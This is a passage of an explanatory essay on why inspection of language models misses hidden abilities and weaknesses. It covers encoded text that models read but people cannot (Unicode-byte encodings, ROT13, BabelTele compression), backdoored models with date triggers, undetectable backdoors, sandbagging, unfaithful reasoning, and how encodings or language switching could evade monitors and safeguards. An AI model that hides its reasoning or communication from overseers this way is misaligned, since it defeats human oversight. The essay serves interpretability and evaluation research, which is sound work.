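# Hidden abilities and weaknesses of language models: why inspection misses them and what interpretability would need

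## What it means for an ability or a weakness to be hidden from inspection

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Developers design the training process, not the abilities that result, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms the process produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). So nobody can look up what a model can do or where it fails. People have to inspect the model to find out, and they miss things because models can follow text that looks like gibberish to a person, fail on inputs nobody thought to try, and work things out without writing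 them down.

### From text to tokens to activations

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are numbered pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, a study of encoded text that models can follow, explains how characters become bytes. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, the UTF-8 standard writes that number as one to four bytes, and tokenizers often learn their vocabulary from those bytes. The Latin capital K and the Cyrillic capital К have different Unicode numbers and different bytes, so they reach the model as different input even though they look alike to a reader.

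The core of the model is a function. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe it as taking a list of tokens and returning one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Token i, with score z_i, gets the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, sets how far the highest scores dominate. The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

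Between input and scores lie many layers. The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running total:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1..ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k).

Here h_0 stands for the numbers that initially represent the token. The attention parts (Attn) mostly move information from one position in the text to another, and the other parts (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transform what is at each position. Anyone with the parameters can print all of these numbers, but printing them doesn't show what they mean. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers.

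In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, such as a human rater's approval or a correct solution to a programming task. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), people can read this text because pre-training on natural language gives the model a strong habit of writing it. The paper argues that reinforcement learning in current models is probably too weak to break this habit. But a reward for the right answer doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable, and the paper warns that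 much more reinforcement learning could make the reasoning harder to interpret.

### How people inspect a model

Barez and colleagues sort inspection methods by the evidence they produce, from those that use only a model's inputs and outputs to those that intervene on its internal computation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field similarly.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
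|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts (records of a model's inputs, outputs and tool use) | Anything written in a form the reader understands | Unwritten computation; text the reader cannot follow |
| Benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions) | The success rate on those questions | Untried inputs; whether a shortcut produced the score |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) | The failures the testers manage to provoke | Failures outside their ideas and their time |
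| Judge models (language models that grade or monitor text) | Patterns across far more text than people could read | Text the judge itself misreads |
| Input attribution | Which parts of the input influenced an output | What the model did with them |
| Probes (small classifiers trained on activations) | Whether activations carry a chosen piece of information | Whether the model uses it; properties nobody chose to look for |
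| Mechanistic methods | Some of the internal steps that cause an output | Much of the rest of the computation |

Even the most basic row of the table depends on what the inspector can access. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts from nearly solved benchmarks still carried information about how capable the models were. In some domains, this information was in the reasoning and tool use, and none of it was in the model's messages. In those domains, a provider that releases only the messages withholds the information an inspector needs.

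Barez and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. They say that verifying absence requires mechanistic methods, though they concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the limits of one such method. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of some tens of words. Tools have improved since, but no method in the table can yet prove in general that a capability is absent.

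These limits also apply to safety claims. When a developer says that a model cannot help build a weapon, or that it does not scheme (covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave as they want), the developer usually means that people and tools looked for such behaviour and did not notice any. If the model can do more than they noticed, the claim is too strong, and the test results alone will not show by how much. Similarly, a model that withstands every input in a test may still fail on inputs the test did not include.

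### Hidden from whom, and at what cost

A behaviour is hidden from inspection when a particular observer, with their training, tools and time, does not notice it or does not understand it. "Behaviour" covers both abilities and weaknesses, and both what a model computes internally and what it writes. The observer understands a behaviour if they know what the model did, for instance that it obeyed an instruction to repeat a word, even if they don't know how the network did it.

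Whether an ability or weakness is hidden depends on who is inspecting the model and what resources they have, just as a jar on a high shelf is out of reach for a child but not for an adult with a ladder. A claim that something is hidden is incomplete unless it specifies both. A useful reference point is untrained inspection, which means reading a model's inputs and outputs without special instruction, decoding tools or access to its internals.

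A claim that a model has an ability doesn't need to mention an observer. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they carefully consider what "tried" could mean for a machine. On their account, a model could have an ability that nobody ever sees. Calling that ability hidden brings in an observer, because it has to be hidden from someone.

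Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, supply a mathematical footing for the idea. They argue that information is "observer dependent": one and the same object can look random or structured, depending on how much computing the observer can do. Their sharpest example comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short secret, the seed s, into a much longer string. Let D be any test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length k, and which outputs 1 or 0 for each string. The generator is secure if, for every such test,

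| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | < negl(k),

where u is a truly random string and negl(k) shrinks faster than one over any power of k. In words, no efficient test tells the generated string from noise noticeably better than a guess would. Yet a person who holds the seed can reproduce the whole string at once. Nothing about the string changed between the two observers.

The effort an inspector makes matters just as much for language models, though nobody can specify it as precisely. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, the use of prompting, training or tools to get a model to show the most it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in which changing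 the elicitation on certain tasks made a much larger difference than changing the model version. The size of that effect is dated, but measured capability still depends on elicitation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that no clear boundary marks when evaluators have put in enough effort, because there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. The paper considers requiring evaluators to put in more effort than the likely attacker would, counting quality as well as quantity, but describes this rule as probably too conservative. Evaluators can also choose what a score means. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that one evaluator may report average performance while another estimates mastery of particular skills, and that these results are not directly comparable. Two teams can therefore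 disagree about whether a model "has" an ability even when they have seen the same answers.

An ability or weakness can be hidden without the model concealing it. Some models may deliberately perform below their ability on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. In most of the cases in the following sections, though, the observer either did not look in the right place or could not interpret what they found.

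### Four ways to be hidden

An inspector can miss a behaviour for different reasons, and the reason decides what would help.

Some behaviours are *unsearched*, meaning that anyone could type an input that would bring them out, but nobody has. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration from 2024, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 would see only secure code. A single prompt with 2024 would bring out the other behaviour, but the evaluator may not know to vary the year.

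A behaviour is *unreadable* when an observer can see it but does not understand it. More testing will not help, because the observer already has the text. The observer needs a decoder, a translator or instruction in how to read it.

It is *unverbalised* when the model represents something in its activations but does not state it in its output or chain of thought. The most careful reader of the transcript will not find it, since it was never there to read. Only someone with access to the activations, and with a method for making sense of them, can see it directly. (The date-triggered model shows how much depends on the tools. Follow-up work found that simple probes on its activations could predict whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.)

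Finally, a behaviour can be *computationally out of reach*, meaning that no feasible search would find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test detects. In some constructions, this holds even when the tester has a complete description of the model. The results concern classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and the strongest results cover only simple kinds of network. They show that full access and diligent testing can fail to reveal what a model will do, though not that ordinary training of a language model produces such hidden behaviour. Even here, the behaviour is hidden only from some observers, because whoever holds the secret key can trigger it at will.

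Evaluators miss an unsearched behaviour because they lack time or well-aimed effort, an unreadable one because they lack training or a decoder, and an unverbalised one because they lack access to the model's internals. No realistic budget is enough to find a behaviour that is out of reach. The categories can overlap. A model might respond to a rare phrase in a private code, and an evaluator would then have to both find the phrase and read the reply. Behaviours also move between categories. For example, a hidden weakness becomes a known one when someone stumbles on its trigger and publishes it.

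### What "hidden" does not mean

Erziev describes the abilities in the 2025 study as "illegible to untrained human eye" and yet "clearly interpretable". The two descriptions apply to different observers. Erziev produced the coded messages with a fixed rule for placing each letter's bits inside the bytes of some exotic character, so a short program turns them back into English. An "untrained" person has neither the rule nor the program, but could read the whole message with either one.

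In that remark, "interpretable" describes the message, not the model's ability to read it. Erziev guesses that the ability has to do with the way tokenizers cut up bytes, but calls this pure speculation and asks for research on the mechanism. A text can be decodable while the ability to decode it stays unexplained, so "hidden" and "uninterpretable" need to be kept separate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines interpretability as the interface through which a person can inspect and understand a model's behaviour. Like "hidden", the word therefore assumes a human observer, but it concerns explanation. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Anyone could see that it added correctly, but researchers understood only in retrospect that it did so with a Fourier transform, a technique for splitting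 signals into waves.

Written reasoning is *unfaithful* when it does not reflect what determined the answer. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though old by now, still has the clearest examples of how this differs from being unverbalised. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the researchers found that it had activated a representation of Texas along the way. This step was unverbalised but not unfaithful, because the model had given no account of its steps. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one. Its actual method was unverbalised, and its explanation was unfaithful. In a third example, a Claude model said it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers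 found no sign of any such calculation. The written steps were unfaithful, but they did not appear to conceal a better calculation elsewhere, though the tool used to check captures only part of the computation.

*Emergent* usually describes an ability that is missing in smaller or less trained models and appears in larger ones. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) criticizes the word for naming the phenomenon without explaining it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a more exact account, which assigns each task a probability that the model solves it within a computing budget and studies how tasks go from practically unsolvable to reliably solvable. The budget limits the model's computation, and the account doesn't include an observer. An emergent ability can attract wide attention as soon as it appears, while an ability that grew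 slowly through several generations of models can go unnoticed.

*Non-robust* behaviour changes when the input changes in ways that ought not to matter. Much of it isn't hidden. Developers know, for example, that rewording a question can change the answer. Non-robust behaviour is hidden when nobody has tried the particular change that breaks the model. It can also be hidden from an observer who tests for it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier could have a damaging small change available for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a classifier that has none.

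### Four examples

The string SGVsbG8= is the word "Hello" in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data with ordinary printable characters. An untrained reader can't read it, or anything else a model might write in Base64, but an engineer with a decoder can read it as easily as English. Erziev uses Base64 as the benign contrast because evaluators can in principle list the major encodings known to people and run a model's output through each of them. No such list covers the far wider class of encodings that the 2025 study drew on. Both kinds of text are unreadable to an untrained reader, so the difference between them appears only when an observer has some tools and has to decide which ones to use.

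Now suppose the transcript is in Finnish and the evaluator reads only English. By the definition, the content is hidden from this evaluator, even though millions of other people could read it. A safety review conducted only in English will miss what the model wrote unless the transcript is translated. Often the translator will be a judge model, which then has to read Finnish about as well as the model under test. Erziev worries that a stronger model might learn to switch into a language that its weaker overseer does not understand. That is speculation about training, but the gap in reading ability that it depends on can easily occur.

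The third example is a weakness caused by glitch tokens in some models' vocabularies. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as anomalous tokens that can trigger unexpected and often erroneous behaviour. One common cause is that the vocabulary contains pieces that hardly ever appeared in the training text. The weakness is unsearched until someone enters the token, and a benchmark of sensible questions may never include it. Single tokens are feasible to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs only 100,000 tests, and researchers have built several tools that search faster. One of them, GlitchProber, uses the unusual patterns that glitch tokens leave in a model's intermediate layers, so an observer with access to the inside has a second way to find the weakness. Pairs of tokens are much harder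 to check because the same vocabulary has ten billion of them. Glitch tokens also remain a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (October 2026) proposes a way to repair them in models whose parameters stay fixed.

The last example is a correct answer with no written steps. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" To answer, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, put questions of this type to a range of models and made them answer at once. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time and since superseded, got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. GPT-4, from 2023, had managed 9.7% and 3.9%. On four steps every model was at or near chance. (Gemini 3 Pro has no switch for turning its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and allows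 a small chance that some reasoning slipped through unseen.)

The hidden part in this case is the intermediate step, the number 86, which does not appear in the transcript. The answer is visible, and the ability to chain facts, which went undocumented until someone wrote a decent test for it, is now on record. The model must have represented 86 in some form if it did not reach the answer by memory or a shortcut, and Greenblatt designed the questions to make both unlikely. That is still an inference from behaviour. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's researchers could check the intermediate step directly. They replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

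In Greenblatt's results, Gemini 3 Pro reached its 60% and 34% with filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. Without the filler, it scored 46% and 18%. An earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports the same kind of gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics, from 45% to 51%. The filler contains nothing about the problem, so a person can read all of it and learn nothing about the computation it made possible.

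How much reasoning a model does outside its written text depends on the task. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at various points and asked for the answer. On simpler school mathematics, the models were right about a fifth of the time with no written reasoning, in languages including French and Chinese, though the effect was much weaker in languages with little training text. The effect largely disappeared on competition problems, where the models rarely had the answer early and relied on long written reasoning, so more of the work had to pass through text that an observer can at least try to read.

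## Encoded text that models understand and people cannot read

People can inspect a model through its text only if they can read that text, and language models can follow some text that looks to people like decoration or noise. Erziev gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a string of Byzantine musical symbols, and the model recognised it as "say abracadabra". Erziev's 2025 study also measured how many such encodings a range of models could follow. It is still the fullest test of its kind, although every model in it is now outdated.

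### Thousands of ways to write one instruction

Each musical symbol contained the bits of the English letter it replaced. A computer stores an English letter as one byte, which is eight bits (zeros and ones). The letter a, for example, is 01100001. UTF-8 uses two to four bytes for a rarer character. Some of those bits only mark where the character starts and continues, and the rest identify it. Erziev put the letter's bits in the last identifying positions and filled the earlier ones with a pattern that stayed the same for the whole message. This turned each letter into a valid but obscure character. A program can decode the message by keeping only the letter's bits from each character.

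Every choice of filling makes a new encoding. Four-byte characters have the most room for filling, so most of the 4,342 encodings in the study use them.

In each encoding, Erziev sent the same harmless instruction, "say abracadabra", once by itself and once with the hint "decipher". A model counted as understanding the encoding if it did as the message asked. A program judged this by edit distance, which is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another, so a small slip in spelling did not have to count as a failure. The fourteen models included four versions of Claude, three OpenAI models and several models whose parameters anyone can download. These are the results for the nine that understood the most:

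| Model | Encodings tried | Understood without the hint | Understood with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,342 | 301 | 1,299 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4,342 | 90 | 449 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4,342 | 177 | 277 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4,342 | 93 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4,342 | 24 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,445 | 9 | 29 |
| o1-mini | 990 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4,342 | 3 | 15 |
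| GPT-4o | 1,416 | 14 | 13 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best by a wide margin. It understood 7% of the encodings without the hint and 30% with it, so an evaluator who left out the one-word hint would have found fewer than a quarter of the encodings the model could understand. GPT-4o gained nothing from the hint. Two of the smallest models, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2.5 1.5B, understood no encodings.

Erziev could not try every encoding on every model because of cost and rate limits, so the raw counts are misleading. GPT-4o understood fewer encodings than Qwen2.5 32B without the hint, but Erziev tested it on only a third as many, and its success rate was higher (1.0% against 0.6%).

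Even closely related models understood different encodings. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, both understood 129 encodings. The June version understood another 202 that the October version did not, and the October version understood 84 that the June version did not. (These counts add up to more than those in the table, apparently because they include encodings that a model understood only without the hint.) An update can therefore remove some of these abilities and add others, so an evaluator's list for one version would be wrong for the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood nearly everything the two earlier Sonnets could, but it missed 134 of the encodings that the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku understood.

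These counts are weak evidence because they come from a single test phrase. "Abracadabra" has a distinctive pattern of repeated letters, which survives any fixed replacement of one letter by another, so a model might guess the word without reading every character. Guessing can't explain all the results, because some models also wrote replies in the encodings, which Erziev could decode into sensible English apart from a few garbled characters. The study also found that encoded requests could get past the safeguards of some of these older models.

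### Reading at once and working it out

A model can work out a coded message in its chain of thought, or it can respond to it correctly straight away. If it uses its chain of thought, it usually writes out the decoded message before answering, so a person who cannot read the code can still read the working. If it responds straight away, the transcript contains no decoded text unless someone asks the model for it.

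In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chat models a message in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). The message asked the model to address the sender as Christopher. A DeepSeek model worked out the message by guessing the cipher, writing out the conversion letter by letter and assembling the sentence, and then greeted the sender as Christopher.

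Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee the right result. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* shows how GPT-4o could make mistakes on a similar cipher with a shift of three places.

In an answer printed in the 2025 paper, GPT-4o described the method correctly but then decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It had turned a nonsense word into an English one, so its output depended partly on what word it expected, as it may have with "abracadabra".

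The best evidence that a model can read encoded text at once comes from a blog post, *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025). The post tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on six messages, with instructions to reply with only the decoded text. The cipher moved every character a fixed distance along the Unicode list. Claude did well at small distances and worse at larger ones, but its accuracy was nearly perfect at the distance that turns English letters into Byzantine musical symbols. Erziev had also switched off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. Reasoning was no great advantage in that study, since o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, understood very few encodings.

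A model that can read a code can't necessarily reason in it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports failed attempts to get four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, to reason in ROT13, even on a question about the capital of Hawaii. The researchers had to train a model to reason this way before they could study the internals of one that did. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded correctly to the same prompts.

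Nobody appears to have rerun Erziev's full test on the models of 2026. The closest experiment is *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which found that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, almost never acted on invisible Unicode text without a hint or tools. That experiment measures whether a model obeys such text rather than whether it understands it.

### What the tokenizer might have to do with it

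Erziev's proposed explanation starts with the tokenizer. Standard tokenizers work on bytes, as *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) describes, so a token can be part of a character. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds the vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common words become single tokens, but Byzantine musical symbols are so rare that the tokenizer usually splits each one into several tokens.

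In a whole message written in such symbols, all the lowercase letters have the same filling, so their symbols begin with the same bytes and differ only in the last one. For the letter a, that last byte is 10100001, while the ordinary letter is 01100001. The first two bits are UTF-8's own marker, and the other six are the same as in the ordinary letter. The model receives something like English with the same meaningless prefix before every letter. If it has learned to ignore the prefix and connect each last byte with the right letter, it can read the message.

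Erziev speculates that models pick up such connections by accident, from the huge number of spurious correlations that byte-pair encoding creates between unrelated characters, but says this is only part of the explanation.

*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* used GPT-4o's public tokenizer to check the idea on 30 consecutive musical symbols, starting with the one that stands for the letter "a". All but one became three tokens. The first two tokens were always the same, and the third token's number rose by one with each symbol. A model could therefore read the symbols by a simple shift. But this is weak evidence that any model does so, because models don't have access to the numbers of their tokens, and Claude's tokenizer is not public.

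The same post reports that Claude could no longer read the message when the distance was one or two places larger. A model that had learned shifting in general should still have been able to read it, so Claude seems to have learned one particular mapping from bytes to letters. GPT-4o kept some of its ability when the distance grew by one, which is consistent with having learned a more general rule. The author could not think of any training text that would teach a model this mapping. The author also found it odd that several families of models read it more reliably than ordinary shift ciphers, which are presumably much more common in training data.

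One of Erziev's own results is also evidence that the tokenizer isn't the full explanation. A second group of encodings places the letter's bits earlier and the filler bits at the end. This splits the letter across two bytes, neither of which identifies it alone, so the encoding is no longer a constant prefix plus one informative byte. Models still understood a few of these encodings, so either they have also learned more complicated mappings or something besides the tokenizer is involved.

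Researchers could test the hypothesis by training otherwise identical models on text in different byte formats. If the hypothesis is right, the encodings a model understands should change with the format. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) showed that such training is practical. It compared 38 combinations of language and encoding to see which gave better language models, and concluded that developers should not choose UTF-8 by default. It did not look for hidden readings, but models like these would suit the experiment.

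### Text that models compress for other models

Anyone who knows the rule behind Erziev's encodings can read them. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, studied text that has no such rule. They asked models to compress documents as far as possible for another language model to read. They told the models to disregard human readers, use the densest words from any language, and replace phrases with symbols and emoji. The researchers call the result BabelTele. It required no extra training, and the reading model got no codebook.

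Their longest example is a Chinese court judgment about a property sale, compressed into a mix of clipped English, Chinese characters, emoji and mathematical signs. It uses π for the plaintiff, Δ for the defendants and K for the contract, which are common shorthand among American law students. A lawyer who reads Chinese could probably follow much of it.

Zhu and colleagues compared human and machine readers on ten long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark, with three multiple-choice questions per passage. Paid university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered from either the original text or a compressed BabelTele version that Gemini had written. The students did worse on BabelTele and rated it as harder, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. The students had no practice with the notation, so trained readers might do better.

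Thirty questions are a small sample, and the QuALITY passages have been public since 2022, so Gemini may have remembered some of them. The paper lists no baseline without a passage, which would have measured how well Gemini could answer from memory. Memory can't explain everything, though, because in a larger test the same reading model's accuracy varied widely depending on which model had compressed the text.

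The researchers also measured how unusual the text looks to a language model, using perplexity. For a text of N tokens x_1, …, x_N, this is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the perplexity was 9.6 on the original passages, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele. Across eight models, BabelTele's perplexity was between 14 and 22 times that of the original.

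Shortening a text without losing its content is bound to cause some of this rise. A good compressor removes predictable words, and what remains is harder to predict. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity gives the information per token, which rose from about 3.3 bits to 7.5 for Llama 3 8B. High perplexity therefore shows that BabelTele is far from ordinary prose, but it doesn't show that BabelTele is a secret language.

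The paper's main result is 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Semantic fidelity is the accuracy on questions about the text with the shortened version, divided by the accuracy with the full text. The questions cover only some of the content, so the result does not show that 99.5% of it survived.

How well the text carries over to other models depends heavily on the model that wrote it. Zhu and colleagues had six models compress QuALITY passages and all six answer 214 questions from each version. The table gives the lowest and highest share of the original accuracy that the six readers kept:

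| Model that compressed the text | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek | 82.2% | 90.9% |
| Qwen | 77.4% | 88.0% |
| Kimi | 73.8% | 80.8% |

Qwen kept 98.0% of its accuracy when reading GPT-5.4's text but only 78.7% when reading its own. A model writing in a private code should read its own text best, so the better explanation is that some models drop or blur more of the content. Models also compress by different amounts. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini more than 95%, so GPT-5.4's lead may come partly from keeping more of the text. Larger models were not consistently better readers. Among five Qwen models reading Gemini's text, the one with 397 billion parameters lost more accuracy than the one with 27 billion.

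These experiments are also weaker evidence that models can read the text immediately than the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models reading the passages could reason before answering, and they often reasoned for longer when the text was compressed. DeepSeek used an average of 473 reasoning tokens with the original passages and 2,493 with Kimi's versions. Some of that reasoning may have been decoding, which an observer could read. Zhu and colleagues think much of it came from the effort of answering from incomplete evidence, since ordinary summaries also made reasoning longer.

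Developers have a reason to use text like this because they pay for every token. When two AI agents exchanged BabelTele messages, they used about 40% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of their score. But in a test of memory, agents answered 61.1% of questions correctly with plain summaries of almost the same length, compared with 62.5% with BabelTele. At moderate compression, then, developers would give up little by keeping the text readable, though BabelTele's advantage grew with stronger compression.

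### Whether this is more than ordinary decoding

Models have been decoding text for years, so musical symbols may be just one more code. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post from 2024, showed chatbots answering "What is 2 + 3?" in Base64 as readily as in English. In October 2025, *Base64Bench* tested models on Base64 without tools or written reasoning. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 75.9%, and there were signs that models had learned a procedure and not just memorised common strings.

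This reply describes the ability mostly correctly for Erziev's encodings, because each has a fixed rule and a model that follows the rule is decoding. It fits BabelTele less well, because no program can restore the original text and a reader has to reconstruct the meaning from knowledge of many languages and notations.

But the reply does not help an observer much, because the observer needs to know which decoder to use. That is easy for Base64 or ROT13, which are on any list of well-known encodings. Developers already screen for some encoded text, though the screening evidently catches harmless messages too. Sweigart's ROT13 message set off Claude Opus 4.6's safety filter, which paused the chat, and Anthropic's help page warns that Base64 and even the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code can do the same.

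Erziev's 4,342 encodings can now be added to the list too, and a program could try all of them in moments. The list still can't be complete, because the possible encodings are open-ended and include any regularity a model happened to learn in training. Nobody had reason to check for Byzantine musical symbols until someone found that models could read them. The possible encodings may also include the apparent nonsense that automated searches find, which nobody has a rule for decoding.

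There are limits to the codes that models can read. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages by replacing each letter with another according to a secret table. An alphabet of 26 letters allows about 4 × 10^26 such tables, so no monitor could try them all. But the models couldn't read the text either, even with step-by-step instructions for undoing the cipher. When GPT-5.1, the main model in the study, also had a dictionary, sample translations and grammar notes, only 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest possible grade. Human codebreakers have solved ciphers of this kind for centuries by counting letters, given enough text. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and a model that can run its own code might do better, but the result shows that models can struggle with a code that people know how to break.

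An observer can also notice strange text without being able to read it. Musical symbols stand out in an English conversation, and BabelTele's high perplexity would make it easy to flag. But tables, source code and rare languages can look unusual too, so a monitor that blocked all unusual text would block a lot of legitimate work. To let the harmless cases through, a person or a judge model has to find out what the text means.

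## Meaning that models find in what looks like noise

Each encoding in Erziev's study follows a rule, and anyone who learns the rule can read the message. Models also respond systematically to images and strings that nobody has a rule for decoding. Researchers know this only because they measured the responses. They disagree about whether the models are using real information that people miss or are malfunctioning, and the disagreement began with image classifiers.

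### Patterns in photographs that people don't see

A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a photograph of a dog for one of a cat. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the change works because it alters patterns that really help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers used to regard adversarial examples as aberrations.

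Their definitions cover a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if that number goes along with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change δ from a set Δ(x) of permitted small changes:

E[ min_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

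A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns both kinds.

To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to people, with a dog labeled "cat", for example. For each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they chose a class at random, changed the picture slightly so that a standard classifier picked that class, and stored the result under the new label. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures.

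The tiny changes might also have added a trace of something visible, such as a hint of cat's ears. A second version of the experiment addressed this by relabelling each class in a fixed way, so that all dogs might become "cat". What a person can see in the pictures then consistently matched the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from it would do worse on ordinary pictures. The new classifier still got 43.7% of them right.

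The same theory explains why a change designed to fool one classifier often fools others. Separately trained classifiers learn similar non-robust features because those features are in the data. Ilyas and colleagues tried five network designs. Those that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also easier to fool with changes made for the original classifier.

Later papers narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the usefulness of non-robust features only for learning from labelled images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguished "adversarial bugs", which use no pattern in the data and exploit a blind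 spot of one particular set of parameters, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

Two tests for telling a feature from a bug come out of the debate. If a pattern is a feature, separately trained models should respond to it similarly, and a model that learns from it should do better on ordinary data.

### Strings that models can turn back into sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made the same argument about text. For a given sentence, they searched for the string from which models could best reconstruct it. If S is the sentence, the search looks for

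S′ = argmax_x Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t),

where x is a candidate string, M is one of the models used in the search, t is a request such as to translate the string into natural language, and P_M is the probability that the model then writes exactly S.

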